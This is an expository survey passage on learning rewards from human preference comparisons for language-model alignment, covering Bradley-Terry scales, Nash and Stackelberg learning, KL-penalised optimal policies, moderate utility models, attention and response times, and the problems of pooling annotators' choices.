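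IPO avoids assuming a link function, but it still averages numbers whose spacing depends on μ. In the three-answer example, if μ always gives A, the rewards of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.95, which puts B 84% of the way from A to C. If μ always gives C, the rewards are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.50, and B is only 49% of the way. A developer choosing by these rewards between B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A would pick B in the first case and the lottery in the second. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence in general, using a formula for IPO's optimal policy in terms of the choice probabilities, the policy that supplied the comparisons and the reference policy.

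### Nash and Stackelberg learning

One way to avoid an arbitrary opponent is to look for a policy that holds its own against all of them. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a network that takes two answers and predicts which one people prefer. They then look for the policy that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π, π′),

where P(π, π′) is the probability that an answer from π beats an answer from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also uses the name "von Neumann winner".

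If one answer beats each of the others more than half the time, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, which is C in the three-answer example. The sizes of the majorities make no difference, which supports the ordinalist view that ranking is enough.

Maximising the Bradley-Terry reward can disagree with maximising the chance of winning, even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Munos and colleagues prove this with their own example, and the three answers A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 2 and 3, also show it. Always giving B has an average reward of 2, while a lottery that gives C with probability 0.65 and A otherwise has an average reward of 1.95. But the lottery's answer beats B 52% of the time (0.65 × 0.73 + 0.35 × 0.12). The large gap between A and B has more weight in the average reward than in the win rate, which counts every lost comparison as one loss.

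The sizes of the majorities start to matter when preferences form a cycle. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use a classic case in which every annotator has a consistent ranking but the group does not. Suppose that 40% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, 35% rank them Y, Z, X, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y 65% of the time, Y beats Z 75% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time. Without a penalty, the methods give different policies:

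- RLHF always gives one answer, and the choice can depend on which pairs the annotators saw. If nobody compared X with Z, the fitted rewards rank X first. If nobody compared X with Y, they rank Y first.
- Nash learning mixes the answers and gives X, Y and Z with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. Every answer wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture.
- Stackelberg learning, which Pásztor and colleagues propose, trains a leader that answers first and a follower that sees the leader's answer and tries to beat it. The leader gives X, because X still wins 40% of the time against its strongest rival, compared with 35% for Y and 25% for Z. The follower replies with Z.

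In formulas, Stackelberg learning replaces the opponent π′ with a policy ω that sees the answer *y*:

max over π of min over ω of E[P(*y*, *y*′)], with *y* drawn from π and *y*′ from ω given *y*.

In their experiments with language models, the follower beat both RLHF and Nash learning, and the leader performed about as well as the Nash policy. A user who dislikes the first answer can ask for another, and if preferences among three answers form a cycle, the follower will give each of them in turn.

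These methods replace a latent utility with probabilities that a developer can observe. This helps if the link function is wrong or no utility function exists. But the probability of winning does not measure how much a win is worth, so the methods rank a slight improvement that everyone notices above a vital one that annotators often miss.

### The best policy under a penalty

RLHF makes the policy pay for moving away from π₀, so it has to weigh a gain in reward against the price of getting it. We can find the best policy exactly. For one prompt, the objective is

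Σ π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

where both sums run over all answers. Define a new policy

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(*y*) · *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log[π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

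β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*).

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the same rewriting to derive DPO. The term log Z does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the divergence. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so that policy is π\*.

The formula shows which changes to the reward matter:

- Adding a constant to every answer to one prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.
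- Multiplying all rewards by *a* has the same effect as dividing β by *a*. Developers tune β by experiment, so they can undo the change.
- Bending the scale, by an increasing transformation that is not affine, changes the policy in a way that no choice of β can undo. The logarithms of π\*/π₀ always have the same relative spacing as the rewards.
- Multiplying the rewards by a different number for each prompt is like using a different β for each prompt, which a single β cannot correct.

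To see the size of the effect, take the chatbot that starts with 20% A, 70% B and 10% C, and train it on different versions of the reward:

| Rewards of A, B, C | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 0, 2, 3 (Bradley-Terry) | 1 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 27.2% |
| 10, 12, 13 | 1 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 27.2% |
| 0, 4, 6 | 2 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 27.2% |
| 0, 1.5, 3 (standard gamble) | 1 | 3.7% | 58.7% | 37.6% |
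| 0, 1, 3 (Bradley-Terry strengths *v*) | 1 | 4.9% | 46.3% | 48.9% |

The last two rows rescale the standard-gamble utilities and the strengths to the range from 0 to 3. All the rewards in the table rank the answers the same way. Yet C is the most common answer in the last row, while B is more than twice as common as C under the Bradley-Terry rewards.

The differences disappear as the penalty shrinks to zero. With β = 0.1, the rewards 0, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 3 both lead to a policy that gives C more than 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues are therefore right that ranking is enough when a developer can pursue the best answer without a penalty. But RLHF penalizes every departure from π₀, and the scale of the rewards determines which departures gain enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

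The same formula applies to methods that replace the reward with a choice probability. In IPO, the exponent is the answer's win rate against μ, divided by β, so training can multiply the odds between two answers by at most *e*^(1/β). Nash learning with a penalty instead uses the win rate against the equilibrium policy. The win rate then acts as a cardinal reward, even when one answer beats all the others.

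### Tasks with several steps

Ranking the rewards for individual steps is not enough for agents that act over many steps, even in a task without chance, because training adds up the rewards along the way. Suppose a bad step earns 0, a middling step 2 and a good step 3. Two middling steps then total 4, which beats the 3 from a good step and a bad one. If a middling step earns 1 instead, the ranking of the steps is unchanged, but two middling steps total only 2 and lose. In a task without chance, it is enough to rank the totals, as *ResponseRank* observes.

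Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward are safe. One of them, potential shaping, gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*) and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ by

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the rate at which the task discounts later rewards. Along any path the terms cancel in sequence, leaving only a contribution from the start and, if the path ends, none from the end (Φ is zero there). For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, this is the constant added to each prompt.

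Another safe change redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same. Suppose an action succeeds or fails with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for success and 0 for failure lead to the same behaviour as a reward of 1 for each. But if the agent moves to a setting where the action succeeds only 10% of the time, the first average falls to 0.2 while the second stays at 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that such redistributions can leave a learned reward almost unconstrained wherever the new setting has different odds.

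For an agent that only maximises its total reward, they find a much larger set of safe changes, because only the best actions in each situation have to stay best. If a chatbot were trained without a penalty, the wrong answers could have any rewards lower than the right answer's. For policies that weigh reward against randomness, as π\* does, only potential shaping and redistribution are safe when β is fixed. The penalty therefore largely explains why a scale is needed rather than just a ranking.

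### Trading one prompt against another

Limited training forces a developer to compare improvements on different prompts. Take the earlier prompts for a rhyme and a drug dose, and suppose that one model does better on the rhyme and another on the dose. Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences between whole models. A model gives a lottery over answers to every prompt, and they assume that the preferences between models obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They prove that some function *r* then ranks the models by the sum

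Σ π(*y* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*)

over all prompts *x* and answers *y*. The proof borrows a result from decision theory in which a person chooses acts whose prizes depend on the state of the world. Prompts take the place of states, and answers take the place of prizes. The sum contains no separate weight for how often a prompt arises, so *r* has to reflect both the prompt's frequency and its importance.

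They also prove that another function *r*′ represents the same preferences exactly when

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *a* · *r*(*x*, *y*) + *b*(*x*),

with *a* positive. Each prompt can have its own constant *b*(*x*), but all prompts share the unit *a*. This is precisely the freedom that RLHF allows a developer who can tune β. If someone doubled the rewards for rhymes and left those for doses alone, the order of answers to each prompt would survive, but some choices between models would reverse.

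Their proof that ordinal labels alone cannot always identify the most preferred model needs just two prompts:

1. Let the available models be M₁, which has the better rhyme, and M₂, which has the better dose. They answer all other prompts alike.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer to each prompt is better. One cares more about the rhyme and prefers M₁, and the other cares more about the dose and prefers M₂.
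3. Both developers give the same labels, so the algorithm returns the same model to both. It is the wrong model for one of them.

More labels would not help, because the two developers agree on every label they could give. But the proof depends on which models are available. If a third model had both the better rhyme and the better dose, the labels would be enough to find it. Training rarely produces a model that gives the better answer to every one of thousands of prompts. A penalty on moving away from π₀ works like a limit on which models are available. In one DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, results got worse on 27% of the prompts they followed while the average improved.

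The proof also assumes that labels contain no errors. The result does not apply to Bradley-Terry, which uses errors to measure gaps in utility, but this method requires equal noise on every prompt. Suppose the noise on prompt *x* has size *s*(*x*), so that the log-odds of a choice are the gap in utility divided by *s*(*x*). The fitted rewards will then equal the true ones divided by *s*(*x*), plus a constant. Their unit will differ from prompt to prompt, which the uniqueness theorem rules out.

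Suppose the better rhyme has a reward 0.2 higher than the worse one, and the correct dose has a reward 5 higher than the wrong one. Annotators judge rhymes well but know little about drugs, so the noise is 0.2 on the first prompt and 5 on the second. They choose the better answer 73% of the time on both, and Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements a gap of 1. If the model starts with even odds on each prompt and β is 1, training raises the probability of the better answer to 73% in both cases. Training on the true rewards would raise it to 55% for the rhyme and 99.3% for the dose. No single β can correct both results, because the rhyme's gap must shrink to a fifth of its size while the dose's gap must grow fivefold.

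In Whitfill and Slocum's example, annotators almost always reject both an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice, so Bradley-Terry gives the two corrections equal importance.

### Comparing improvements across prompts

Asking which improvement matters more, the better rhyme or the correct dose, supplies what the labels lack. Under the theorem for whole models, this is the same as asking for a preference between M₁ and M₂. Someone who prefers M₂ reveals that

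*r*(dose, right) − *r*(dose, wrong) > *r*(rhyme, better) − *r*(rhyme, worse).

The developer can find the ratio of the two gaps by making one of the improvements uncertain. If a certain improvement in the rhyme is as good as an increase of 4 percentage points in the chance of the correct dose, the rhyme gap is 4% of the dose gap. When the scale within each prompt is already known, one such equality fixes the unit of one prompt relative to another, so linking *n* prompts takes *n* − 1 equalities. According to *ResponseRank*, ranking comparisons by strength is enough alone, under reasonable assumptions, to identify the utility function up to a linear transformation. Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common measure by asking annotators what they would pay for each improvement.

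Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers across prompts, which is different from comparing improvements. They would show an annotator a rhyme and a dose and ask which is the better answer. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, so they expect annotators to make fewer mistakes, and they prove this for rewards with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. But the developer's trade-off doesn't determine whether a given rhyme is better than a given dose, because preferences between models leave the constants *b*(*x*) free. An annotator who has to choose may well judge how well each answer responds to its own prompt, and so rate a perfect rhyme as highly as a correct dose.

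### Bending the scale on purpose

If the Bradley-Terry scale has no special authority, a developer can try to improve it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, begin with a goal for the finished policy. It should produce the answers that the original model would give, filtered so that good ones become more likely:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · (probability that *y* is good)^(1/β),

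where ∝ means "proportional to". Comparing this with the formula for π\* shows that the reward must be the logarithm of the probability that *y* is good. Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under Bradley-Terry, the transformed reward is therefore

*u*(*y*) = log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(reference)),

where σ is the logistic function. Subtracting the reference reward is essential, because the free constant for each prompt would change the result of a curved transformation.

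The new scale rises almost in a straight line below the reference and flattens above it. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and a second answer 99.9% of the time. With raw rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by ten. With transformed rewards, the factor is 1.01. Wang and colleagues consider the smaller factor more sensible, since both answers are excellent and a learned model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

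The transformation also changes how rewards for different qualities combine. For example, one answer might beat the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum, because the second answer's very high score makes up for its poor one. If the two judgments are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good in both respects. The trained policy is then 1.8 times as likely to produce the first answer as the second, if both were equally likely before training.

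Wang and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. The reference was a stock refusal for the harmlessness dataset and the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 answers from the original model for the helpfulness dataset. Policies trained on transformed rewards did better at the same distance from π₀ and exploited the reward model's errors less. These results support the transformed rewards as a practical tool, but they don't show that the rewards match the strength of anyone's preferences. In the three-answer example, B lies 88% of the way from A to C if A is the reference and 74% of the way if C is. The person's choices are the same either way, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's definition of "good".

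Later work applies deliberate transformation to methods without a reward model. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that Nash learning averages win probabilities and so ignores their spread. An answer that wins half its comparisons against every opponent has the same average as one that beats half its opponents 95% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. They replace the average with a risk measure from mathematical finance that can give extra weight to the worst cases. In their experiments, this improved safety without significantly lowering the overall win rate. They also describe a 2026 method by Sabbaghi and colleagues that applies entropic risk to ordinary reward training, which amounts to ranking policies by the average of an exponential function of the reward.

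## Whether one person's choice frequencies measure strength of preference

In the three-answer example, Bradley-Terry makes the step from A to B twice as large as the step from B to C, because the person chooses more consistently between A and B. That is right only if the greater consistency comes from a larger difference in value, but people also choose consistently when two options are easy to compare.

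### Savage's pony and two bicycles

Leonard Savage put the problem to R. Duncan Luce in a private letter, and Luce and Patrick Suppes reported it in 1965. In He and Natenzon's retelling, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still can't decide between it and the pony. But when a parent insists on a choice between the two bicycles, the child immediately picks the one with the bell.

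Suppose the child picks the plain bicycle over the pony 50% of the time, the better bicycle over the pony 52% of the time, and the better bicycle over the plain one 99% of the time. If choice frequencies order differences in utility, the even split means that the plain bicycle and the pony have the same utility. The better bicycle is then as far above the pony as above the plain bicycle, so the child should pick it equally often against either. No link function can fit these frequencies, because it would have to assign two different probabilities to the same difference in utility.

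Baccelli and Mongin describe a version in which the child chooses the pony slightly more often than the plain bicycle, and the better bicycle slightly more often than the pony. Differences in utility add up, so two small ones should make a fairly small one, yet the child almost always picks the better bicycle over the plain one. Frequencies of 52%, 52% and 99% would rule out the logistic link, which predicts 54% for the last pair, but not every link, because a very steep one could rise from 52% to 99% as the gap doubles. The version with the even split is therefore the stronger objection. Baccelli and Mongin report that Luce and Suppes could not fully answer Savage.

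A developer can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to the child's choices. In the even-split version, with equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted model puts the pony about halfway between the two bicycles and gets all three frequencies wrong by 17 percentage points. For example, it predicts that the child will pick the better bicycle over the pony 69% of the time.

### Ease of comparison

He and Natenzon describe several experiments that show the same pattern. In 1969, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. They paired one rectangle with each of two slightly smaller ones, which had equal areas. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the other had a different shape. The difference in area was the same in both pairs, so only the ease of comparison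 can explain the gap.

The pattern also appears in preferences. In a 2012 experiment, researchers adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until each of 21 students chose them about equally often. They then offered a third lottery that was plainly better than the safer one. The students chose it 95% of the time over the safer lottery but 78% of the time over the risky one. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which a strong utility requires. Such violations are frequent, according to a 1992 review that He and Natenzon quote.

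The moderate utility model, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, accounts for them by dividing the difference in utility by a distance:

P(*a*, *b*) = F([*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)] / *d*(*a*, *b*)).

The distance *d* is small for options that are alike and easy to compare. It is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from *a* to *c* is never more than the distance from *a* to *b* plus the distance from *b* to *c*. Thurstone's general formula has this form, with the standard deviation *s* as the distance. In his simplest case, as in Bradley-Terry, the distance is the same for every pair.

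The child's choices fit a model in which the plain bicycle and the pony each have a utility of 0 and the better bicycle has a utility of 0.1. The distance is 0.02 between the two bicycles and 1 between the pony and either bicycle. The difference in utility divided by the distance is then 5 for the two bicycles and 0.1 for the better bicycle and the pony. With a logistic link, the child chooses the better bicycle over the plain one 99% of the time and over the pony 52% of the time.

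He and Natenzon prove that the model can represent choices among a finite set of options if and only if those choices satisfy moderate transitivity. If a person picks *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* at least half the time, they must pick *a* over *c* more often than the smaller of those two frequencies, unless all three are equal. The model implies this because the utility gap from *a* to *c* is the sum of the gaps from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, while the triangle inequality limits the distance from *a* to *c* to at most the sum of the corresponding distances. The ratio of gap to distance for *a* and *c* therefore can't be lower than both of the other ratios. Choices would contradict the model if, for example, someone picked *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* 95% of the time but *a* over *c* only 51% of the time.

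But with the extra term, most of the information about strength of preference can no longer be recovered from the frequencies. He and Natenzon show that the frequencies identify the ranking and some comparisons of distance, but do not determine *u*, *d* and F. In the three-answer example, even if the developer knows that the link is logistic, B can lie anywhere from 0.44 to 0.89 of the way from A to C, depending on the distances chosen. This range includes both the standard gamble's 0.5 and Bradley-Terry's 0.67. If the link is also unknown, B can lie anywhere between A and C.

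A developer would need further assumptions to narrow the range, such as a formula that calculates the distance between two answers from their features. In the lottery experiment, and in another on frogs choosing mates by their calls, the distances that He and Natenzon infer from choices agree with distances between the options' measured attributes. This suggests that such a formula is possible, though one for texts would have to be found separately.

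### Spelling slips and medical errors

Bradley-Terry also overstates small but obvious differences when people compare chatbots' answers. The spelling error in Whitfill and Slocum's example is like the missing bell on the plain bicycle. Annotators almost always notice it, so the model gives correcting it as much weight as correcting dangerous medical advice.

Choice frequencies can understate a large difference between two answers when the difference is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". Annotators may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because the annotators miss a subtle error in one of them. In both cases, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gives the two answers similar rewards.

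More data of the usual kind does not help. As Whitfill and Slocum note, most pairs have just one label, so the network still has to infer each frequency from similar pairs. Suppose 10,000 pairs contain a spelling slip, which an annotator catches 99% of the time, and another 10,000 contain a hidden error in a drug dose, which the same annotator catches 60% of the time. A network that learns both frequencies perfectly will assign a reward gap of 4.6 to the spelling slip and 0.4 to the dose error. Ten times as many pairs would make these estimates more precise but would not bring them closer to how much each error matters.

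Single labels also make the problem harder to detect. To check whether one person's choices are consistent with any strong utility, a developer needs that person's choice frequencies for particular pairs. Estimates from a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot replace them, because the model's frequencies are always consistent with some strong utility.

### When the noise varies

If a person is equally noisy on every pair, the size of the noise affects only the unit of the fitted rewards. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each annotator a reliability and sets the log-odds of a choice to that reliability times the difference in reward. It fixes the unit by rescaling the rewards to a standard size, which requires no extra data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the noise depend on information about the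 annotator. Both approaches let noise vary between annotators but not between the pairs one annotator judges, so neither fits Savage's child, who is reliable about bicycles and unreliable about ponies.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, let the noise vary from answer to answer. Their network predicts an average reward *r* and a standard deviation *s* for each answer, and the probability of choosing the first of two answers is

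Φ([*r*₁ − *r*₂] / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)).

They prove that adding a constant to every *r*, or multiplying every *r* and *s* by the same positive number, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. These changes alter only the zero and the unit. With only a few answers, the relative spacing of the rewards is also uncertain, though the proof doesn't show this. Three answers have three averages and three standard deviations, which leaves four unknowns after the zero and the unit are fixed, but there are only three choice frequencies to determine them. In the three-answer example, if judgments of C are twice as noisy as judgments of A, a suitable level of noise for B puts B 58% of the way from A to C. If judgments of C are half as noisy, B lies 74% of the way. The developer's other system averages 0.6, which lies between these values, so the two fits lead to opposite decisions.

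To identify both functions, Fang and colleagues add two labels for each answer, which they call anchors. One records whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁, and the other whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing the two thresholds. Then

*s* = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *r* = τ₁ + *s* · *z*₁.

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passed the first 98% of the time instead, its average would still be 1, but its standard deviation would be ½.

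The proof requires the probability of passing each threshold and assumes that these judgments have the same noise as the comparisons. In the experiments, Fang and colleagues generated the labels with an existing reward model or with language models acting as judges, rather than collecting them from the people who made the comparisons. On one dataset, the accuracy of a small reward model on a standard benchmark rose from 73% without anchors to as much as 82% with them. But accuracy depends only on ranking, and the labels also added information from other models, so this improvement does not show that the method recovered the strength of anyone's preferences.

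Adding independent noise to each option's value also cannot capture ease of comparison in general. It can fit Savage's child if judgments of the pony are noisy. But the child would presumably choose at once between the pony and the same pony with a new saddle. If each pony's value varied independently by a large amount, that choice would be nearly random.

### Attention and default responses

Xing's model lets the noise vary from pair to pair and adds another distortion. The log-odds of choosing answer *i* over answer *j* are

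η + β · [*v*(*i*) − *v*(*j*)],

where *v* is the reward the person would assign after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how much attention the person gives the comparison. The default η is a tendency to choose one answer whatever its value, perhaps because of its position or format. Both can differ for every pair.

Comparisons alone cannot separate these three quantities. Xing proves this by choosing any rewards and any levels of attention, then setting each default to the observed log-odds minus β · [*v*(*i*) − *v*(*j*)], which fits the data perfectly. In the three-answer example, the log-odds are 2 for B over A, 1 for C over B and about 3 for C over A. Suppose A is really the best answer and C the worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and β is always 1. Defaults of 3, 2 and 5, respectively, then reproduce all three frequencies,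 so the data don't determine even the ranking of the answers.

If there are no defaults, choice frequencies determine the ranking of the options but not the spacing between their utilities, because a change in attention can offset any change in spacing. Suppose A has utility 0 and C has utility 1. The same frequencies fit B at 0.5, with attention levels of 4 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 3 for A and C, or B at 0.9, with levels of about 2.2, 10 and 3. Attention here is the inverse of distance in the moderate utility model, except that the distances need not satisfy the triangle inequality.

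Unequal attention can also make a Bradley-Terry fit rank answers in the wrong order, even when a person usually picks the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At one level of attention, a person picks the best over the middle answer 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60% of the time, and the middle over the worst 88% of the time. When the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their total wins. It ranks the middle answer first because that answer's advantage over the worst is so easy to see that it wins the most comparisons overall. Unequal noise therefore matters even to developers who only want a ranking.

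Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was circular, so no single score per model could explain it. The average was 2.5% in simulations where Bradley-Terry was true. The excess is statistically significant but small. Since the votes combine many people and prompts, it doesn't show that any one person's attention varied.

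Bradley-Terry recovers the rewards up to their zero and unit if attention is equal on all pairs and there are no defaults, but these are assumptions about the person. Xing examines response times and eye movements as possible further evidence, but does not prove that any extra data would restore identification. The data come from an existing experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and the true difference was known. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of that difference. Response times carried some information, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a rise in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as large as the rise associated with one step in accuracy. Gaze might therefore help measure defaults, although people may also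 look longer at the option they are about to choose.

### Larger differences and faster choices

Defenders of choice frequencies can reply that a larger difference is usually easier to notice, so among options that are equally easy to compare, more consistent choice should mean a larger difference. The person in the example at least passes Luce's test for the Bradley-Terry formula. But passing doesn't prove that the scores measure value. Xing shows that if attention is uniform and a default works like a bonus attached to each answer, such as a liking for a familiar format, Bradley-Terry fits perfectly and its scores equal the reward plus the bonus.

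*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can replace some of the assumptions about noise. The argument relies on two patterns documented in the paper's 2018 version. As the difference between two stimuli grows, people choose more accurately and faster. Both patterns extend to preferences. In a 1951 experiment on gambles, for example, people chose the option with the higher estimated utility more often when the difference in utility was larger.

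Without any assumption about noise, we can't infer anything about a person's preferences from choice frequencies, not even which of two options has the higher average utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses between 1 for certain and a 5% chance of 20, and their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. The person takes the sure sum 60% of the time, but on the other occasions they prefer the gamble by enough that its average utility is higher.

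Response times can expose such cases if a large momentary difference leads to a fast choice. Suppose a person picks *x* over *y* with probability *p*. Let F*ₓ*(*t*) be the share of the choices of *x* that they make within time *t*, and F*ᵧ*(*t*) the same share for *y*. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that *x* has at least as high an average utility as *y* if

*p* · F*ₓ*(*t*) ≥ (1 − *p*) · F*ᵧ*(*t*) for every *t*.

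In other words, by any deadline the researcher sets, the person has picked *x* at least as often as *y*. If the choices of *y* were rare but came from very large differences, they would be fast, so *y* would lead at some early deadline.

This result gives only a ranking. To compare the sizes of differences, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the noise is symmetric around the average difference *m*. The momentary difference then exceeds 2*m* as often as it falls below zero, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The person picks the better option fastest when the difference exceeds 2*m*, and these choices make up a share (1 − *p*)/*p* of all the times the person picks it. The response time at that percentile is therefore the time the person takes when the difference is 2*m*, and a shorter time means a larger average difference.

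The developer would take the 14th percentile of the response times when the person picks B over A (*p* = 0.88), and the 37th percentile when they pick C over B (*p* = 0.73). If the first time is shorter, the step from A to B is larger than the step from B to C. This improves on inferring differences from frequencies alone because the noise need not be the same size for both pairs.

But this comparison assumes that speed depends on the size of the difference in the same way for every pair. Savage's child hesitates between the pony and either bicycle, but immediately picks the better bicycle over the plain one. Response times would again suggest that the better bicycle is much further above the plain bicycle than above the pony, although the child is evenly split between the plain bicycle and the pony. When people compare chatbots' answers, response times also depend on how long the answers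 take to read. Response times are most useful for comparing differences when the pairs take similar effort to read and judge.

### Whether people who waver have strengths of preference

Baccelli and Mongin raise a more basic objection. Theorists developed models of random choice for people who either have no stable ranking of the options or have one but make mistakes when they choose. Baccelli and Mongin think it would be very strange to credit such people with an ordering of preference differences, which requires more structure than a ranking. They find the idea no more plausible if the randomness comes from changes in the preferences themselves.

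The objection is strongest for people who have no stable ranking. But a strong utility exists for such a person only if their choice frequencies meet demanding consistency conditions. When one exists, ranking *a* above *b* if the person picks *a* more than half the time gives a consistent order. The person's choices then have more structure than the word "noisy" suggests, although this does not prove that the structure consists of strengths of preference.

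The objection is weaker for people who have a ranking but make mistakes. Someone can misread an answer or lose concentration and still have a settled view that one improvement is larger than another. The person in the three-answer example wavers on every pair but judges the step from A to B to be larger than the step from B to C. Their errors are compatible with an ordering of differences, and may be evidence of it if they become rarer as the difference grows.

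Whether one person's choice frequencies measure strength of preference has to be tested for each kind of comparison. A developer could ask the same person to choose repeatedly between the two answers in each pair, and also to say directly which of two pairs they have the stronger preference about. Some pairs would differ in one obvious respect and others in many. If the choice frequencies and the direct judgments rank pairs in the same order within each group but not between groups, choice frequencies can measure strength of preference only among pairs that are about equally easy to compare.

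## What choice frequencies mean when many people are pooled

Reward models usually learn from single labels by many annotators, so the choice frequencies they fit describe the group rather than any one person. Suppose people choose answer Y over answer X 70% of the time. Every annotator might pick Y on 70% of occasions, or 70% of annotators might always pick Y while the other 30% always pick X. Bradley-Terry puts Y's reward 0.85 above X's in both cases. But in the second case, the 70% is only the share of annotators who prefer Y, and it contains no information about how strongly anyone prefers either answer.

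With one anonymous label per annotator, the two cases look the same in the data, but a developer could tell them apart by asking each annotator the same question twice. Wavering annotators would repeat their first choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while firm ones would always repeat it.

### A slight majority and a strong minority

Pooling can also reverse a decision. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90% of people slightly prefer Y, with a utility of 1 against 0.5 for X. The other 10% find Y offensive and give it −10 against 0.5 for X. Each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities. The first row of the table shows the result, and the second adds another population for comparison:

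| Gap in favour of Y, for 90% | Gap in favour of Y, for 10% | Pooled choices of Y | Fitted gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10.5 | 56% | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| 0.478 | −3 | 56% | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The pooled fit ranks Y above X in both populations, although X has the higher average utility in the first. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the two populations produce the same choice frequency. The logistic curve is nearly flat for large utility gaps, so once the minority rejects Y 95% of the time, stronger feelings can lower the pooled frequency of choosing Y by at most half a percentage point.

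Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the same problem arises with every nonlinear link function. With a linear one, the average frequency would depend only on the average gap. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels, whatever continuous link people's choices follow.

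### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the more harmless one. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users have high incomes. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

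Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives. Shirali and colleagues' example of three equally common types of reader shows the effect:

| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
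| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Win rate against the other two | 42% | 67% | 42% |

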